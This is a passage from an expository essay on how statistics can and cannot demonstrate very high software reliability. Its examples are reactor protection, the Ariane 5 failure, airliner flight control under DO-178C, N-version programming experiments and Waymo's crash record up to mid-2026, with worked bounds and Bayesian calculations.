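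An assessor who knew both frequencies could have calculated that k was 10,000. The old record gave a bound of 3/100,000, or 0.00003, which becomes 0.3 when multiplied by k. The true value is 0.01, so the new bound is correct, but it is too high to support a safety case. To support a pfd of 0.001 in the new use, the old record would have to contain 30 million demands without failure. About 3,000 failure-free tests drawn from the new profile would support the same claim.

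No value of k is large enough if the new use includes demands that could never have occurred in the old one, because p(x) is then zero. The old record gives no bound on how often the program will fail on them. If such demands make up a share s of the new use, and no other demand becomes more than k times as likely, the most that an assessor can say is

new pfd ≤ s + k × old pfd.

If each flight counts as one demand, s was 1 for Ariane 5, so the formula can't limit the probability of failure to anything below 1, no matter how many times Ariane 4 had flown.

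The old bound already allows for a demand that was possible in the old use but happened not to occur, because 3/n is an upper limit on the total probability of all failing demands, including those nobody has seen. But the assessor still needs to know how much more common such a demand will become in the new use, and the old record is little help with demands it does not contain.

### Rescaling a bound from the code

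Two uses of a program can also be compared by which parts of it they run. In *Rescaling Reliability Bounds for a New Operational Profile*, Bishop (2002) starts with the worst-case bound N/(eT) for a program with N initial faults after T tests, and works out how much the bound should change for a new operational profile.

He divides the program into segments, which are stretches of code that always run from beginning to end. He assumes that each fault lies in one segment, that faults are equally likely in every line, and that a fault causes failures in proportion to how often its segment runs. If segment j has L(j) of the program's L lines, and runs q(j) times per demand in the old use and q′(j) times in the new one, the bound changes by the factor

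S = Σ (L(j)/L) × q′(j)/q(j).

This is the average change in how often a line runs. In Bishop's example, a program runs a common section and then one of two branches, and all three parts are the same length. Testers ran one branch 99% of the time, but users run the two branches equally often.

| Segment | Lines | Runs per demand in testing | Runs per demand in use | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common section | 10 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
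| First branch | 10 | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| Second branch | 10 | 0.01 | 0.50 | 50 |
| **Average** | | | | **17.2** |

The bound rises by a factor of about 17. The k-fold rule would give a factor of 50, because it assumes the worst case, in which every fault is in the second branch. Bishop's factor is an average over the places where a fault might be, so the actual rise can be larger.

If the testers had used the two branches equally and the users then preferred one of them 99 times in 100, the ratios would be 1, 1.98 and 0.02. Their average is 1, so the bound would not change. Bishop calls this "fair" testing. Loops and shared subroutines usually prevent a perfectly fair test of a real program, but extra tests of the least-used code make the bound less sensitive to a change of use. In his 2013 post, Bishop added that operating experience under several different profiles comes closer to fair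 testing than experience under one. The client's 100 million hours would be stronger evidence if they came from many kinds of product.

Segments that never ran during testing need separate treatment, because q(j) is zero. Bishop assumes that a fault in such a segment causes a failure every time the segment runs. If a program of 1,000 lines has 10 faults and 20 of its lines have never run, those 20 lines contain 0.2 faults on average. If the new use runs them on one demand in a hundred, they add at most 0.002 to the expected pfd. To give a figure here, the k-fold rule needs a separate estimate of how often the new demands will occur, and it then counts them all as failures. Bishop's figure can be lower because he also assumes that the number of faults is known and that they are evenly spread.

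Bishop tried the method on a program that decides whether to shut down a reactor, using three patterns of random input. After tests with mostly central values, the calculated factor for rescaling the bound for a switch to mostly extreme values was 346, because the code for extreme values had hardly run. After tests in which all values were equally likely, the factor was only 1.2. He also measured how often each of the program's 12 known faults caused a failure under each pattern. When he used these measurements to simulate a switch from mostly central to evenly spread values, the failure probability rose sharply but stayed below the rescaled bound. Results from a second program, with 28 known faults, also fitted the theory. However, Bishop tried only these two programs, and he knew the number of faults in both.

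Bishop acknowledges that his assumption that failures increase only when a segment runs more often can be challenged. The same code can also fail more often because it receives more of the values that make it fail, as happened on Ariane 5. The alignment program ran for 50 seconds in flight mode on both Ariane 4 and Ariane 5, so the faulty conversion ran about as often on each, and Bishop's factor for that part of the code would have been about 1. The only difference was that the number being converted was larger on Ariane 5. ESA's *Ariane 501* (1996) lists corrective measures for this, including switching off the alignment program after lift-off and running simulations of real trajectories on the electronics of the reference units.

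## Flight control software and the target of one failure in a billion hours

Civil aviation regulators want any failure that could destroy an airliner to happen less often than about once in a billion flight hours. Software on many airliners could cause such a failure, but nobody can test a program for long enough to show that it meets the target. Engineers and statisticians have looked for other ways to justify confidence in the software.

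### Where the figure comes from

The International Federation of Airworthiness explains that the target comes from dividing a larger allowance. An aircraft's systems together should cause less than one accident per 10 million hours, or 10⁻⁷ an hour. If a typical large aircraft has 100 failure conditions that could cause a fatal accident, such as a total loss of flight control, each one gets a hundredth of the total, or 10⁻⁹ an hour.

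The target looks less extreme over a whole fleet. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) cites a calculation for 1,000 aircraft over 30 years. A failure with a rate of 10⁻⁹ an hour has about a 10% chance of happening at least once in that time, which implies about 100 million flight hours, or 3,300 a year for each aircraft. If all 100 failure conditions only just met the target, the fleet could expect about ten fatal accidents. A program that caused one fatal accident every million hours would have ten times the accident rate allowed for the whole aircraft.

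Regulators also have a rule that does not depend on probabilities. *AC 25.1309-1A* (1988), a circular from the US Federal Aviation Administration, tells designers to assume that any single component may fail during a flight, however unlikely that is. The failure should not prevent the aircraft from continuing its flight and landing safely.

### DO-178C

DO-178C, published in 2011 by the US standards body RTCA, is the main guidance for software on civil aircraft. It assigns software to levels according to how serious a failure would be, and the higher levels require more checking. As Daniels and Tudor note, DO-178C warns that developing software to a level "does not imply the assignment of a failure rate". An earlier edition explained that its committee had hoped to set numerical requirements for software errors, but decided that no available method of estimating their probability was trustworthy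 enough.

The 10⁻⁹ requirement, as Littlewood and Strigini quote it, excluded software faults. They object that this leaves a gap in the argument for the aircraft's safety. If the figure comes from an analysis of the risk to the aircraft, they argue, it has to cover every cause of failure, including design mistakes.

### How long a test would take

By the rule used for Sizewell B, 95% confidence in a failure rate below 10⁻⁹ an hour requires 3/10⁻⁹, or 3 billion, failure-free hours. One unit running continuously would take about 342,000 years to accumulate them. If each aircraft flew 3,300 hours a year, a fleet of 1,000 would take about 900 years. The 27,012 commercial jets that Daniels and Tudor count in service worldwide would take 34 years, even if they all ran the same unaltered program.

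In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli made the case with a stricter requirement, a 10⁻⁹ probability of failure on a 10-hour flight, or about 10⁻¹⁰ an hour. They calculated the average time testers would wait for the first failure of a system that only just met this requirement.

| Copies on test | Expected time to the first failure |
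|---|---|
| 1 | 1,141,550 years |
| 10 | 114,155 years |
| 100 | 11,415 years |
| 10,000 | 114 years |

Butler and Finelli, who worked at NASA, say that such systems are so expensive that testers can rarely run more than ten copies.

The reactor tests at Sizewell B were practical because real emergencies are rare and simulated ones are quick. Butler and Finelli show that if a program received one input a day, and testers could run each input in a tenth of a second, the expected testing time before the first failure would be only 1.3 years. Flight control software receives ten or more inputs a second, so there are no long gaps between inputs for testers to skip.

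Computers have become much faster since then. Ten thousand simulated copies running at ten times normal speed would complete 3 billion hours in about three and a half years. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, accept that very long simulated tests have become feasible, but point out that doubts about the test equipment and the oracle then become more important. Omitting a situation from the simulation could also undermine the result, as with the reactor's simulated emergencies. A situation that occurs once in 100 million hours and always causes a failure would by itself make the failure rate ten times the target.

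Reliability growth models, which forecast how the failure rate falls as programmers fix faults, do not shorten the wait. Butler and Finelli fitted one to an experiment with six programs. In the first program, the probability of failure per input fell from 0.98 after the first correction to 0.00077 after the sixth, and on the fitted curve it fell by a factor of about four with each correction. The target requires a probability of 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁵ per input, which the curve reaches after 23 corrections. But programmers cannot correct the 23rd fault until it causes a failure, and that would take 340,000 years on average. For the other five programs, the wait for the last fault they would need to correct ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years.

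### Three versions and a vote

Engineers protect aircraft against broken hardware by installing spare units. N-version programming applies the same idea to design faults. Several teams each write a program from the same specification, all the programs run at once, and the system uses the output that the majority produce.

If three versions each fail with probability p on an input, and fail independently, the probability that at least two fail together is

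3p² − 2p³, or about 3p².

Suppose each of three programs has a probability p = 10⁻⁶ of failing on a given run, and the programs run once a second. Each program then fails about once in 280 hours. If the failures are independent, the chance that at least two programs fail on the same run is about 3 × 10⁻¹², or 1.1 × 10⁻⁸ an hour, so the combined system would fail less than once in 90 million hours.

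The calculation holds only if the versions fail independently. If every failure affected exactly two of the three versions, the majority would be wrong with probability 1.5p, and the system would fail about once in 185 hours, more often than any single version.

Butler and Finelli argue that no feasible test can establish independence at the level that aviation requires. Suppose each version fails once in 10,000 hours and two fail together once in 100,000 hours. A year of testing would probably reveal no joint failure. Someone who then assumed independence would calculate a joint failure rate of 3 × 10⁻⁸ an hour, more than 300 times too low. Showing that the joint failure rate is below 10⁻⁹ an hour would take as much testing as showing the same for a single program.

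### Knight and Leveson's experiment

An experiment on less reliable programs can still show whether versions tend to fail together. Knight and Leveson published the best-known one in 1986, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. They asked nine students at a university in Virginia and 18 at one in California to each write a program for a simple anti-missile system. The program had to read simulated radar data, check 15 conditions and decide whether to launch an interceptor.

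The students worked separately and could not discuss the project with one another. Each had 15 worked examples to check their program against, and each finished program had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson generated a different set of tests for each program, because a common set might have removed the same faults from all of them. They then ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs and compared each program's 241 results per input with those of a carefully checked reference program.

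Six of the 27 programs never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1% of the inputs. But two or more failed on the same input 1,255 times. *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), a post on the blog Shape of Code, gives the number expected if the programs failed independently as 127. Knight and Leveson's test statistic was 100.51, above the 2.33 needed to reject independence at the 99% level. On two inputs, eight programs failed together.

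In one pair, a program from Virginia failed 2,297 times in the million tests and one from California failed 936 times. They failed on the same test 325 times, but if their failures had been independent, this would have happened only about twice.

Some of the shared faults came from the mathematics of the problem. Four programmers compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles. That is correct in exact arithmetic, but the cosine barely changes near 0° and 180°, so rounding can make two different angles look equal. Others forgot one of the possible arrangements when checking whether three points lay on a straight line. Knight and Leveson thought none of the common faults they examined came from an unclear specification.

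Proponents of N-version programming attacked the experiment. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused some of them of making inaccurate statements about it. They had cautioned in the original paper that the result might not extend to other programs, and that several versions could still be more reliable than one, though by less than the theory predicted.

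A recent repetition supports both points. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) had AI coding agents write 69 programs in three languages from the same specification, and 48 passed the acceptance test. In a million tests, two or more programs failed on the same test 429 times, compared with the 115 expected if they failed independently. Ron and colleagues traced many of these joint failures to parts of the specification that were difficult or, contrary to Knight and Leveson's view, ambiguous.

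Voting still reduced failures, from an average of 387 for a single program to 131 for a group of three. But if the failures had been independent, the average group of three would have failed less than once. About two-thirds of the possible groups never failed, but the tests were too short to show that those groups met the aviation target. Knight and Leveson estimated that a million of their test cases represented about 20 years of use. Twenty years without failure support a failure rate of about 2 × 10⁻⁵ an hour, which is 20,000 times the target.

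Two versions of a program can also be useful without a vote. According to Knight and Leveson, the Airbus A310 had two different programs for its slats and flaps, the movable surfaces that give a wing more lift at low speed. If the two outputs differed by too much, the system disconnected itself, and the crew could land safely without it. This design does not protect the aircraft when both programs make the same mistake.

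### An even chance of running as long again

Littlewood and Strigini's 1993 article asked what an assessor should believe about a program that has run for t₀ hours without failing. They treated failures as a Poisson process with an unknown rate λ. An assessor with almost no prior knowledge might treat all values of λ as equally likely. After t₀ failure-free hours, her updated distribution for λ has density t₀e^(−λt₀). The probability that the program runs for another t hours is e^(−λt), averaged over that distribution:

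∫ e^(−λt) t₀e^(−λt₀) dλ = t₀/(t₀ + t), with λ running from 0 to infinity.

If t equals t₀, the probability is one half, as it was for an equally long run of reactor demands. A program that has run for 1,000 hours without failure has a 99% chance of completing the next 10, but only about one chance in a million of completing the next billion. An assessor would need to have already seen a billion hours without failure to give the program an even chance of completing another billion.

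An assessor with relevant experience can start from a better prior, but then nearly all her final confidence comes from that prior. Suppose she wants to conclude that a program has an even chance of running for a million hours without failure, but can test it for only 1,000 hours. With a prior of the same general form, she must already believe before the test that the program has an even chance of running for 999,000 hours without failure, and the test raises that figure by only 0.1%.

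### Conservative Bayesian inference

An expert often has an opinion about a program before anyone tests it, but usually cannot describe a complete prior distribution. He may be able to say only that he is 90% confident that the probability of failure on demand (pfd) is at most 10⁻⁴. In 2011, Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues proposed in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* that an assessor should assume the least favourable prior consistent with such a statement. This method is called conservative Bayesian inference.

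Suppose that, before testing, the assessor puts 90% of the probability somewhere between 0 and 10⁻⁴ and the other 10% somewhere above 10⁻⁴. She then sees 1,000 demands without a failure and wants to know how confident she can be that the probability of failure on demand (pfd) is at most 10⁻³.

The least favourable case puts the 90% exactly at 10⁻⁴ and the 10% just above 10⁻³. If the 90% were at a lower pfd, a clean run would be more likely and would count more strongly in the program's favour. If the 10% were below 10⁻³, it would support the claim, and if it were much higher, the clean run would nearly rule it out.

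The two possibilities predict 1,000 clean demands with these probabilities:

- If the pfd is 10⁻⁴, (1 − 0.0001)¹⁰⁰⁰ = 0.905.
- If the pfd is just above 10⁻³, (1 − 0.001)¹⁰⁰⁰ = 0.368.

By Bayes' theorem, the assessor's confidence in 10⁻³ is at least

(0.9 × 0.905) / (0.9 × 0.905 + 0.1 × 0.368) = 0.957.

So an expert who starts with 90% confidence in the stronger claim and then sees 1,000 demands without a failure can have at least 95.7% confidence in the weaker one. The table shows how this minimum depends on the expert's starting confidence.

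| Prior confidence that the pfd is at most 10⁻⁴ | Confidence in 10⁻³ after 1,000 clean demands | After 3,000 clean demands |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 71.1% | 93.7% |
| 90% | 95.7% | 99.3% |
| 99% | 99.6% | 99.9% |

The method never raises confidence in the expert's original claim. If the assessor asks about 10⁻⁴ instead of 10⁻³, the least favourable prior puts the doubtful 10% just above 10⁻⁴, where the expected test results are almost exactly the same as for the other 90%. The assessor's confidence therefore stays at 90% however long the test lasts.

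Bishop and colleagues mainly studied a different quantity, the probability that the next demand fails. Before any testing, this probability could be as high as 0.10, because the least favourable assumption is that the doubtful 10% represents a program that always fails. After 1,000 clean demands, it can be at most about 0.00014. A little testing helps so much because it quickly rules out very bad programs. The least favourable prior depends on the question, so an assessor has to work it out again for each new one.

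The method does not make it practical to demonstrate that software meets the aviation target. The same arithmetic applies to hours of operation, so an expert who starts with 90% confidence that the failure rate is at most 10⁻¹⁰ an hour would need a billion failure-free hours to support 95.7% confidence that it is at most 10⁻⁹.

### Where the 90% comes from

The expert might base his 90% on the developers' past work. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) give a formula for this. If a development method has met its target on all n earlier projects, and the assessor began with no opinion about the method, the probability that it will succeed next time is

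(n + 1)/(n + 2).

With eight successes out of eight, the formula gives the new project a 90% chance of meeting the target. But this requires knowing that the eight earlier programs met it. For a probability of failure on demand of 10⁻⁴, showing this at 95% confidence takes about 30,000 demands without a failure for each program, which is difficult but possible. For 10⁻⁹ failures an hour, each program would need 3 billion hours without a failure. The formula also assumes that the new project is a fair sample from the same population as the old ones, and Littlewood and Strigini say that nobody has a convincing measure of how similar two software projects are.

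Without such a record, the 90% is a matter of judgement, and experts can differ, as they did over Sizewell B. Bishop and colleagues add that nobody established how confident the assessors there were in the pfd of 10⁻³ they finally accepted. Experts must also not base their figure on test results that the assessor is about to use, because she would then count those results twice.

### A probability that the software has no faults

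Most recommended practices, such as code reviews and proofs, aim to prevent or remove faults. Littlewood and Strigini argue in their 2011 article that evidence of good practice therefore helps estimate the probability that a program has no faults, but provides little direct information about how often a faulty program would fail.

A claim that a program probably has no dangerous faults is useful for aircraft because it holds for any length of service. A program with a failure rate of exactly 10⁻⁹ an hour has about a 90% chance of getting through a fleet's 100 million hours without failing. An assessor who is 90% sure that a program has no dangerous faults can make the same prediction without estimating a rate. However, a program with the stated rate is very unlikely to fail in its first year, whereas if the assessor is wrong and the program has a fault, it could fail on its first flight.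 Flight tests and early service can rule out the faults that would cause the most frequent failures.

Bishop and colleagues extend their method to include a probability that the program is fault-free. In their calculation, any starting probability above zero approaches 1 as the program handles more demands without failing. This is less conservative than it looks, because under the prior they choose, which is the least favourable for predicting the next failure, a faulty program fails often enough for a long test to expose it. But a program that fails once in a trillion demands would almost certainly pass the same tests as a fault-free one.

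An assessor again needs a basis for the starting probability. A mathematical proof is good evidence, but people and proof tools make mistakes. To turn a proof into a probability, the assessor would need to know how often "proved" properties turn out to be false, and Littlewood and Strigini complained in 2011 that nobody was recording this.

### The aviation record

Daniels and Tudor think the practical evidence is better than these arguments suggest. DO-178B, the predecessor of DO-178C, appeared in 1992. They say that in nearly 30 years of use, investigators have not attributed any hull loss (the destruction of an aircraft) in passenger service to DO-178B or DO-178C software that failed to meet its requirements. They conclude that following the guidance has been enough.

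In their 2022 letter, Littlewood and Strigini call the record "extraordinarily impressive" and accept that the software may have achieved ultra-high reliability. But they point out that this statistical evidence became available only after the aircraft had flown. Daniels and Tudor want to use it to show that new software is safe before it enters service. Littlewood and Strigini say that Daniels and Tudor would then have to show that most earlier systems had met the 10⁻⁹ target, and that they had met it because their developers followed DO-178B or DO-178C.

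Both steps are difficult. If airliners flew a billion hours in that period without such an accident, the record supports an average rate of at most 3 × 10⁻⁹ an hour for all the software on an aircraft together, which is close to the target for a single failure condition. But this average covers many aircraft types and could conceal a few poor programs among many good ones. A single type with 1,000 aircraft would fly about 100 million hours in 30 years, and even with no such accident, that would support a limit no lower than 3 × 10⁻⁸ an hour. The record also cannot separate the effect of the guidance from that of backup systems, cautious design changes and pilots who cope with failures.

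Littlewood and Strigini say an assessor could still legitimately use the record as part of the prior for a new aircraft type. They expect the resulting estimate to give too high a probability of a catastrophic failure during the type's lifetime, though testing and early service could reduce it.

### The 737 MAX

Daniels and Tudor's claim covers only software that failed to meet its requirements. They name several accidents in which the software met its requirements but the requirements were unsafe. In 1993 an Airbus A320 ran off the end of the runway at Warsaw. The software would not deploy the ground spoilers and reverse thrust until both main landing gear legs registered the aircraft's weight, which delayed the braking.

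The two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, are the best-known examples. The aircraft's MCAS system could automatically push the nose down based on the measured angle of attack, which is the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. After a sensor failed, the software applied full nose-down trim, as its requirements specified.

If testers had fed MCAS a million false sensor readings and compared its commands with the specification, they would have recorded a million successes and calculated an upper bound of 3 × 10⁻⁶ on its probability of failure on demand. The arithmetic would have been correct, but the testers would have counted the behaviour that led to the crashes as a success because it matched the specification. Three teams working from the same requirements would probably have written three programs that pushed the nose down at the same time, and a proof that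 the code met its specification would have succeeded.

To include faults like this in a failure rate, an assessor has to define failure by what happens to the aircraft, and the oracle must use a standard of safe flight that is independent of the software's requirements. Daniels and Tudor call requirements the weak link in aviation software and want engineers to concentrate on improving them. The FAA's rule about single failures is useful because it does not depend on a failure rate. An engineer applying it would assume that the sensor had failed and ask whether the crew could still land the aircraft.

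## Automated road vehicles and evidence from miles driven

About one person dies for every 100 million miles driven in the United States. Waymo's robotaxis now cover that distance in about six months. Their record is long enough to measure how often some kinds of crash happen, but Waymo keeps updating its software and moving into new cities, so the record does not come from one unchanging system.

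### Kalra and Paddock's calculation

In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation calculated how far a driverless fleet would have to travel to show that it was at least as safe as human drivers. American roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. By the rule used for Sizewell B, the fleet would have to drive 3/(1.09 × 10⁻⁸), or about 275 million, miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its rate was no higher. This would take 100 cars 12.5 years, driving day and night at 25 miles an hour. By 2016, Google's 55 test cars had driven about 1.3 million miles.

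A fleet whose true death rate is a fifth of the human rate would still have a 45% chance of failing this test by having at least one death in 275 million miles. Kalra and Paddock therefore also considered fleets that have some fatal crashes. If a fleet's death rate is 20% below the human rate, testers need about 11 billion miles for an 80% chance of showing, at 95% confidence, that the fleet is safer. If the rate is only 5% lower, they need 215 billion.

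Kalra and Paddock also found that measuring a death rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same 100 cars. In a 2025 mailing-list exchange, *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, Derek Jones called the 400 years "just silly", because 100,000 cars driving an hour a day could cover the distance in 14 years. Strigini (2025) replied that Kalra and Paddock were asking how to justify mass use before anyone allows it. A regulator who lets 100,000 cars onto the road to collect the evidence has already allowed mass use.

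That is roughly what has happened since, on a smaller scale. Waymo (2023) reported its first million miles with no human driver in the car. By the end of June 2026, the company had driven 271.3 million such miles in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. At its recent pace, it would have passed 275 million in early July.

### Waymo's record to June 2026

Waymo publishes its crash rates next to a benchmark for human drivers. The benchmark comes from police-reported crashes on surface streets in the same areas, weighted towards the parts of each city where Waymo drives most. Waymo counts every crash in each category, regardless of fault. The counts below are derived from the differences and percentages Waymo publishes, and the intervals are calculated with the exact Poisson method it uses.

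| Outcome | Waymo crashes | Expected from human drivers | Waymo crashes per million miles (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 0.67 (0.58 to 0.78) |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 0.29 (0.23 to 0.37) |
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 0.011 (0.002 to 0.032) |

The first two rates are now fairly precise. The third is uncertain by a factor of more than ten, but even its upper limit is far below the human rate of 0.21.

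To calculate an upper bound from a small count, an analyst looks for the expected number of crashes, m, at which seeing so few would be unlikely. For k crashes and 95% confidence, m is the solution of

e^(−m) (1 + m + m²/2 + … + mᵏ/k!) = 0.05.

Dividing m by the number of miles, n, gives the bound on the rate.

| Crashes seen | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **95% upper bound** | 3.00/n | 4.74/n | 6.30/n | 7.75/n | 16.96/n |

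Three serious crashes in 271.3 million miles give a bound of 7.75/271.3, or 0.029 per million miles, which is 87% below the benchmark. (The interval in the first table reaches 0.032 because it leaves a 2.5% chance of error at each end instead of 5% at one end.)

In its first million miles, Waymo had two collisions serious enough to report to the police. The same arithmetic gives an upper bound of 6.3 such collisions per million miles. The national average is about 3.3, so those miles could not rule out a collision rate nearly twice the average.

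### Why deaths are still too rare

Waymo says it has not driven far enough to draw statistical conclusions about deaths, and it reports them only as part of the "serious injury or worse" category. Even with no deaths, the upper bound on the death rate after 271.3 million miles would be 1.1 per 100 million miles, about the same as the national rate. One fatal crash would raise the bound to 1.7, and two would raise it to 2.3.

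The national rate is also a poor benchmark for a taxi service because it covers motorway driving, lorries and motorcycles, and because it changes over time. It fell from 1.73 deaths per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013 (Kalra and Paddock).

Crash rates also depend on whether you count crashes or crashed vehicles. If two cars each drive 100 miles and then hit each other, there has been one crash in 200 miles, but one crashed vehicle per 100 miles. A fleet operator records a crash whenever one of its cars is involved, so Waymo compares its rate with the number of crashed vehicles per mile. In 2022 the United States had 1.9 police-reported crashes per million miles but 3.3 crashed vehicles. Using the lower figure as the benchmark would make a driverless fleet look about 1.7 times as dangerous as it is.

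Because deaths are rare, another approach is to count more common events. In a mailing-list discussion of Kalra and Paddock's RAND report, *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take* (2016), Bishop suggested comparing crashes, since seat belts and airbags will still protect people in driverless cars. He estimated that about a million miles would be enough. The report's table gives 1.6 million miles if no crashes occur. Thomas added that the cars would have to drive "under the same range and frequency of conditions" as the human drivers.

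However, a low crash rate does not guarantee a low death rate. Waymo's cars have 82% fewer injury crashes and 95% fewer serious ones than human drivers, so the ratio of minor to serious crashes evidently differs between the two. Nobody yet knows whether the reduction in deaths is larger or smaller than these.

### Criticisms of the comparison

In *Waymo hits 170 million miles while avoiding serious mayhem*, Hawkins (2026) reported that some safety advocates consider the company's data incomplete. Waymo itself lists several weaknesses in its method, though most of them look too small to explain the difference.

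Drivers do not report every crash to the police. Waymo adjusts the benchmark for injury crashes on the assumption that 32% go unreported, a national estimate that may not be accurate for the cities where it operates. Without the adjustment, human drivers would be expected to have about 700 injury crashes instead of 1,024, and Waymo's reduction would be 74% instead of 82%. Waymo makes no such adjustment for serious crashes.

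Waymo counts a crash as serious only if a police report confirms it, and lists the case as "unknown" if it cannot get the report in time. If three of the unknown cases turned out to be serious, the number of serious crashes would double from three to six, but the upper bound would still be 80% below the benchmark.

The benchmark also includes drunk and distracted drivers. Many people would expect a driverless car to match a sober, attentive driver, but Waymo says nobody has good figures for how many miles such drivers cover. Kalra and Paddock cite alcohol as a factor in 41% of fatal crashes. If removing drunk drivers cut serious crashes by as much, the expected number would fall from 58 to 34, still far more than three. In a study with Waymo, the insurer Swiss Re used another demanding benchmark, cars built from 2018 to 2021. Over 25 million miles, Waymo had 90% fewer injury claims than those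 cars.

Waymo chose the method and the benchmarks, but journals have reviewed the papers behind them, and anyone can download the data and repeat the calculations. An order from the federal road safety regulator makes the crash reports compulsory.

### Whether one mile is like another

Using a single rate for the whole fleet assumes that every mile is sampled from the same operational profile. The city figures show how much the rate depends on that profile.

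| Area | Million miles | Human injury crashes per million miles | Waymo injury crashes per million miles | Waymo serious crashes | 95% bound, serious crashes per million miles | Human serious crashes per million miles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 92.1 | 1.95 | 0.56 | 1 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| San Francisco | 82.4 | 6.71 | 0.67 | 2 | 0.08 | 0.39 |
| Los Angeles | 67.1 | 2.49 | 0.86 | 0 | 0.04 | 0.15 |
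| Austin | 21.1 | 3.25 | 0.52 | 0 | 0.14 | 0.17 |
| Atlanta | 8.6 | 6.44 | 0.81 | 0 | 0.35 | 0.22 |

Human drivers have more than three times as many injury crashes per mile in San Francisco as in Phoenix, but Waymo's rate is only about 20% higher in San Francisco. Waymo's highest rate is in Los Angeles, where the human rate is fairly low. The roads that are hard for people are evidently not always the ones that are hard for the software, so a new city's human crash rate is a poor guide to what Waymo's will be.

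Waymo's advantage over the benchmark also depends on the type of crash. It had 96% fewer injury crashes between vehicles at intersections, but only 48% fewer rear-end injury crashes. Its overall advantage would probably be smaller in a city with few dangerous intersections and a lot of stop-and-go traffic.

Waymo's miles in Atlanta are too few on their own to show that it has fewer serious crashes than human drivers. Waymo lists a 100% reduction there, but average human drivers would have had only about two serious crashes over the same distance, with a 15% chance of none. The upper bound on Waymo's serious-crash rate from Atlanta alone is above the human rate. To conclude that Waymo causes fewer serious injuries in Atlanta, an analyst has to rely partly on the record from the other four areas.

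Some conditions are missing from the record. None of the five areas gets much snow, and Waymo excludes motorways from the comparison because it has driven few miles on them. As with any change of profile, miles already driven cannot put a limit on the failure rate in conditions they did not include. Waymo also cannot adjust for the time of day, although crash rates are higher late at night, because the human mileage figures are annual averages.

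### Software updates

The 271.3 million miles also come from many software releases. Strictly, each release is a new system with no record of its own, like any program after a fix. Waymo pools the releases because dividing the miles would make each estimate less certain. It says that it uses the pooled figure to measure its effect on road safety so far, and approves each new release through a separate process. The pooled figure suits that use, but it does not separately measure the risk of the current release, which is the one carrying passengers today.

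Testing each release separately would be practical for some outcomes. To show a serious-crash rate below the human rate of 0.21 per million miles, a release would need about 14 million miles without a serious crash. Waymo has said it drives over 4 million miles a week, so this would take about three and a half weeks if the whole fleet ran the same software. Showing a death rate below the national average would take well over a year, with no software updates in that time.

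Pooling miles across software releases can hide a bad release. Suppose Waymo installed a release with a serious-crash rate of 0.21 per million miles, which is the average human rate and about 19 times Waymo's past rate. In the first two weeks, the fleet would drive 8 million miles and have an expected 1.7 serious crashes. It would have a 19% chance of having none, in which case the extra miles would slightly lower the pooled upper bound on the crash rate. If it had two, the pooled bound would rise only to 0.038 per million miles, still 82% below the human rate.

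Even after a long run of improvements, the next update may be a bad one. Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, fitted reliability growth models to 51 months of Waymo's disengagements, occasions when a human test driver took over. In a longer version of the work, *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) recommend using forecasts from such models for planning but not for decisions about safety.

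They also suggest why the failure rate might stay roughly constant through updates. A car may have a simple safety system, separate from the machine-learning software, that stops the car when something goes wrong. If engineers leave that system alone, it may catch most of the new faults. But they acknowledge that updating the main software changes the kinds of failure the safety system has to catch.

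### A replacement that is probably better

Engineers usually have some reason to think that a new version is at least as good as the old one, and regulators sometimes accept similar arguments. The US Food and Drug Administration has a simplified process for medical devices that are "substantially equivalent" to one already on sale, and French railway law requires a changed system to be at least as safe as before. In *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*, Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020) calculated how much such a belief supports confidence in the new version's reliability. They used conservative Bayesian inference, which starts from the least favourable prior.

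Suppose a power station replaces its protection system. The assessor is 99% confident that the old system's probability of failure on demand (pfd) is at most 0.001, and 90% confident that the new system is no worse than the old one. The new system is sure to have a pfd of at most 0.001 only if both beliefs are true. In the worst case the 1% and 10% doubts do not overlap, so she can be only 89% confident of that. The least favourable assumption about the other 11% is that the new system always fails, so its expected pfd could be as high as

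0.89 × 0.001 + 0.11 × 1 = 0.111.

In general, suppose she has confidence c that the new system is no worse than the old one, and doubt α, smaller than c, about whether the old system's pfd is at most p. The worst-case probability that the new system fails on a demand is then 1 − (c − α)(1 − p). Successful tests of the new system soon lower this figure, because a system that always fails cannot pass any.

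| Clean demands on the new system | Worst-case expected pfd if 90% confident it is no worse | If 99% confident |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.111 | 0.021 |
| 10 | 0.0051 | 0.0017 |
| 1,000 | 0.00104 | 0.00101 |
| 10,000 | 0.0010 | 0.0010 |

A few clean tests of the new system therefore help a great deal. But the worst case never falls below 0.001, however many tests it passes, because the assessor's stated beliefs allow for an old system with a pfd of exactly 0.001 and a new one that is no better. She needs a stronger belief about the old system to go lower. If she also gives the old system a 50% chance of having no faults, 10,000 clean demands bring the worst case down to 0.000037, even with 90% confidence in the new system.

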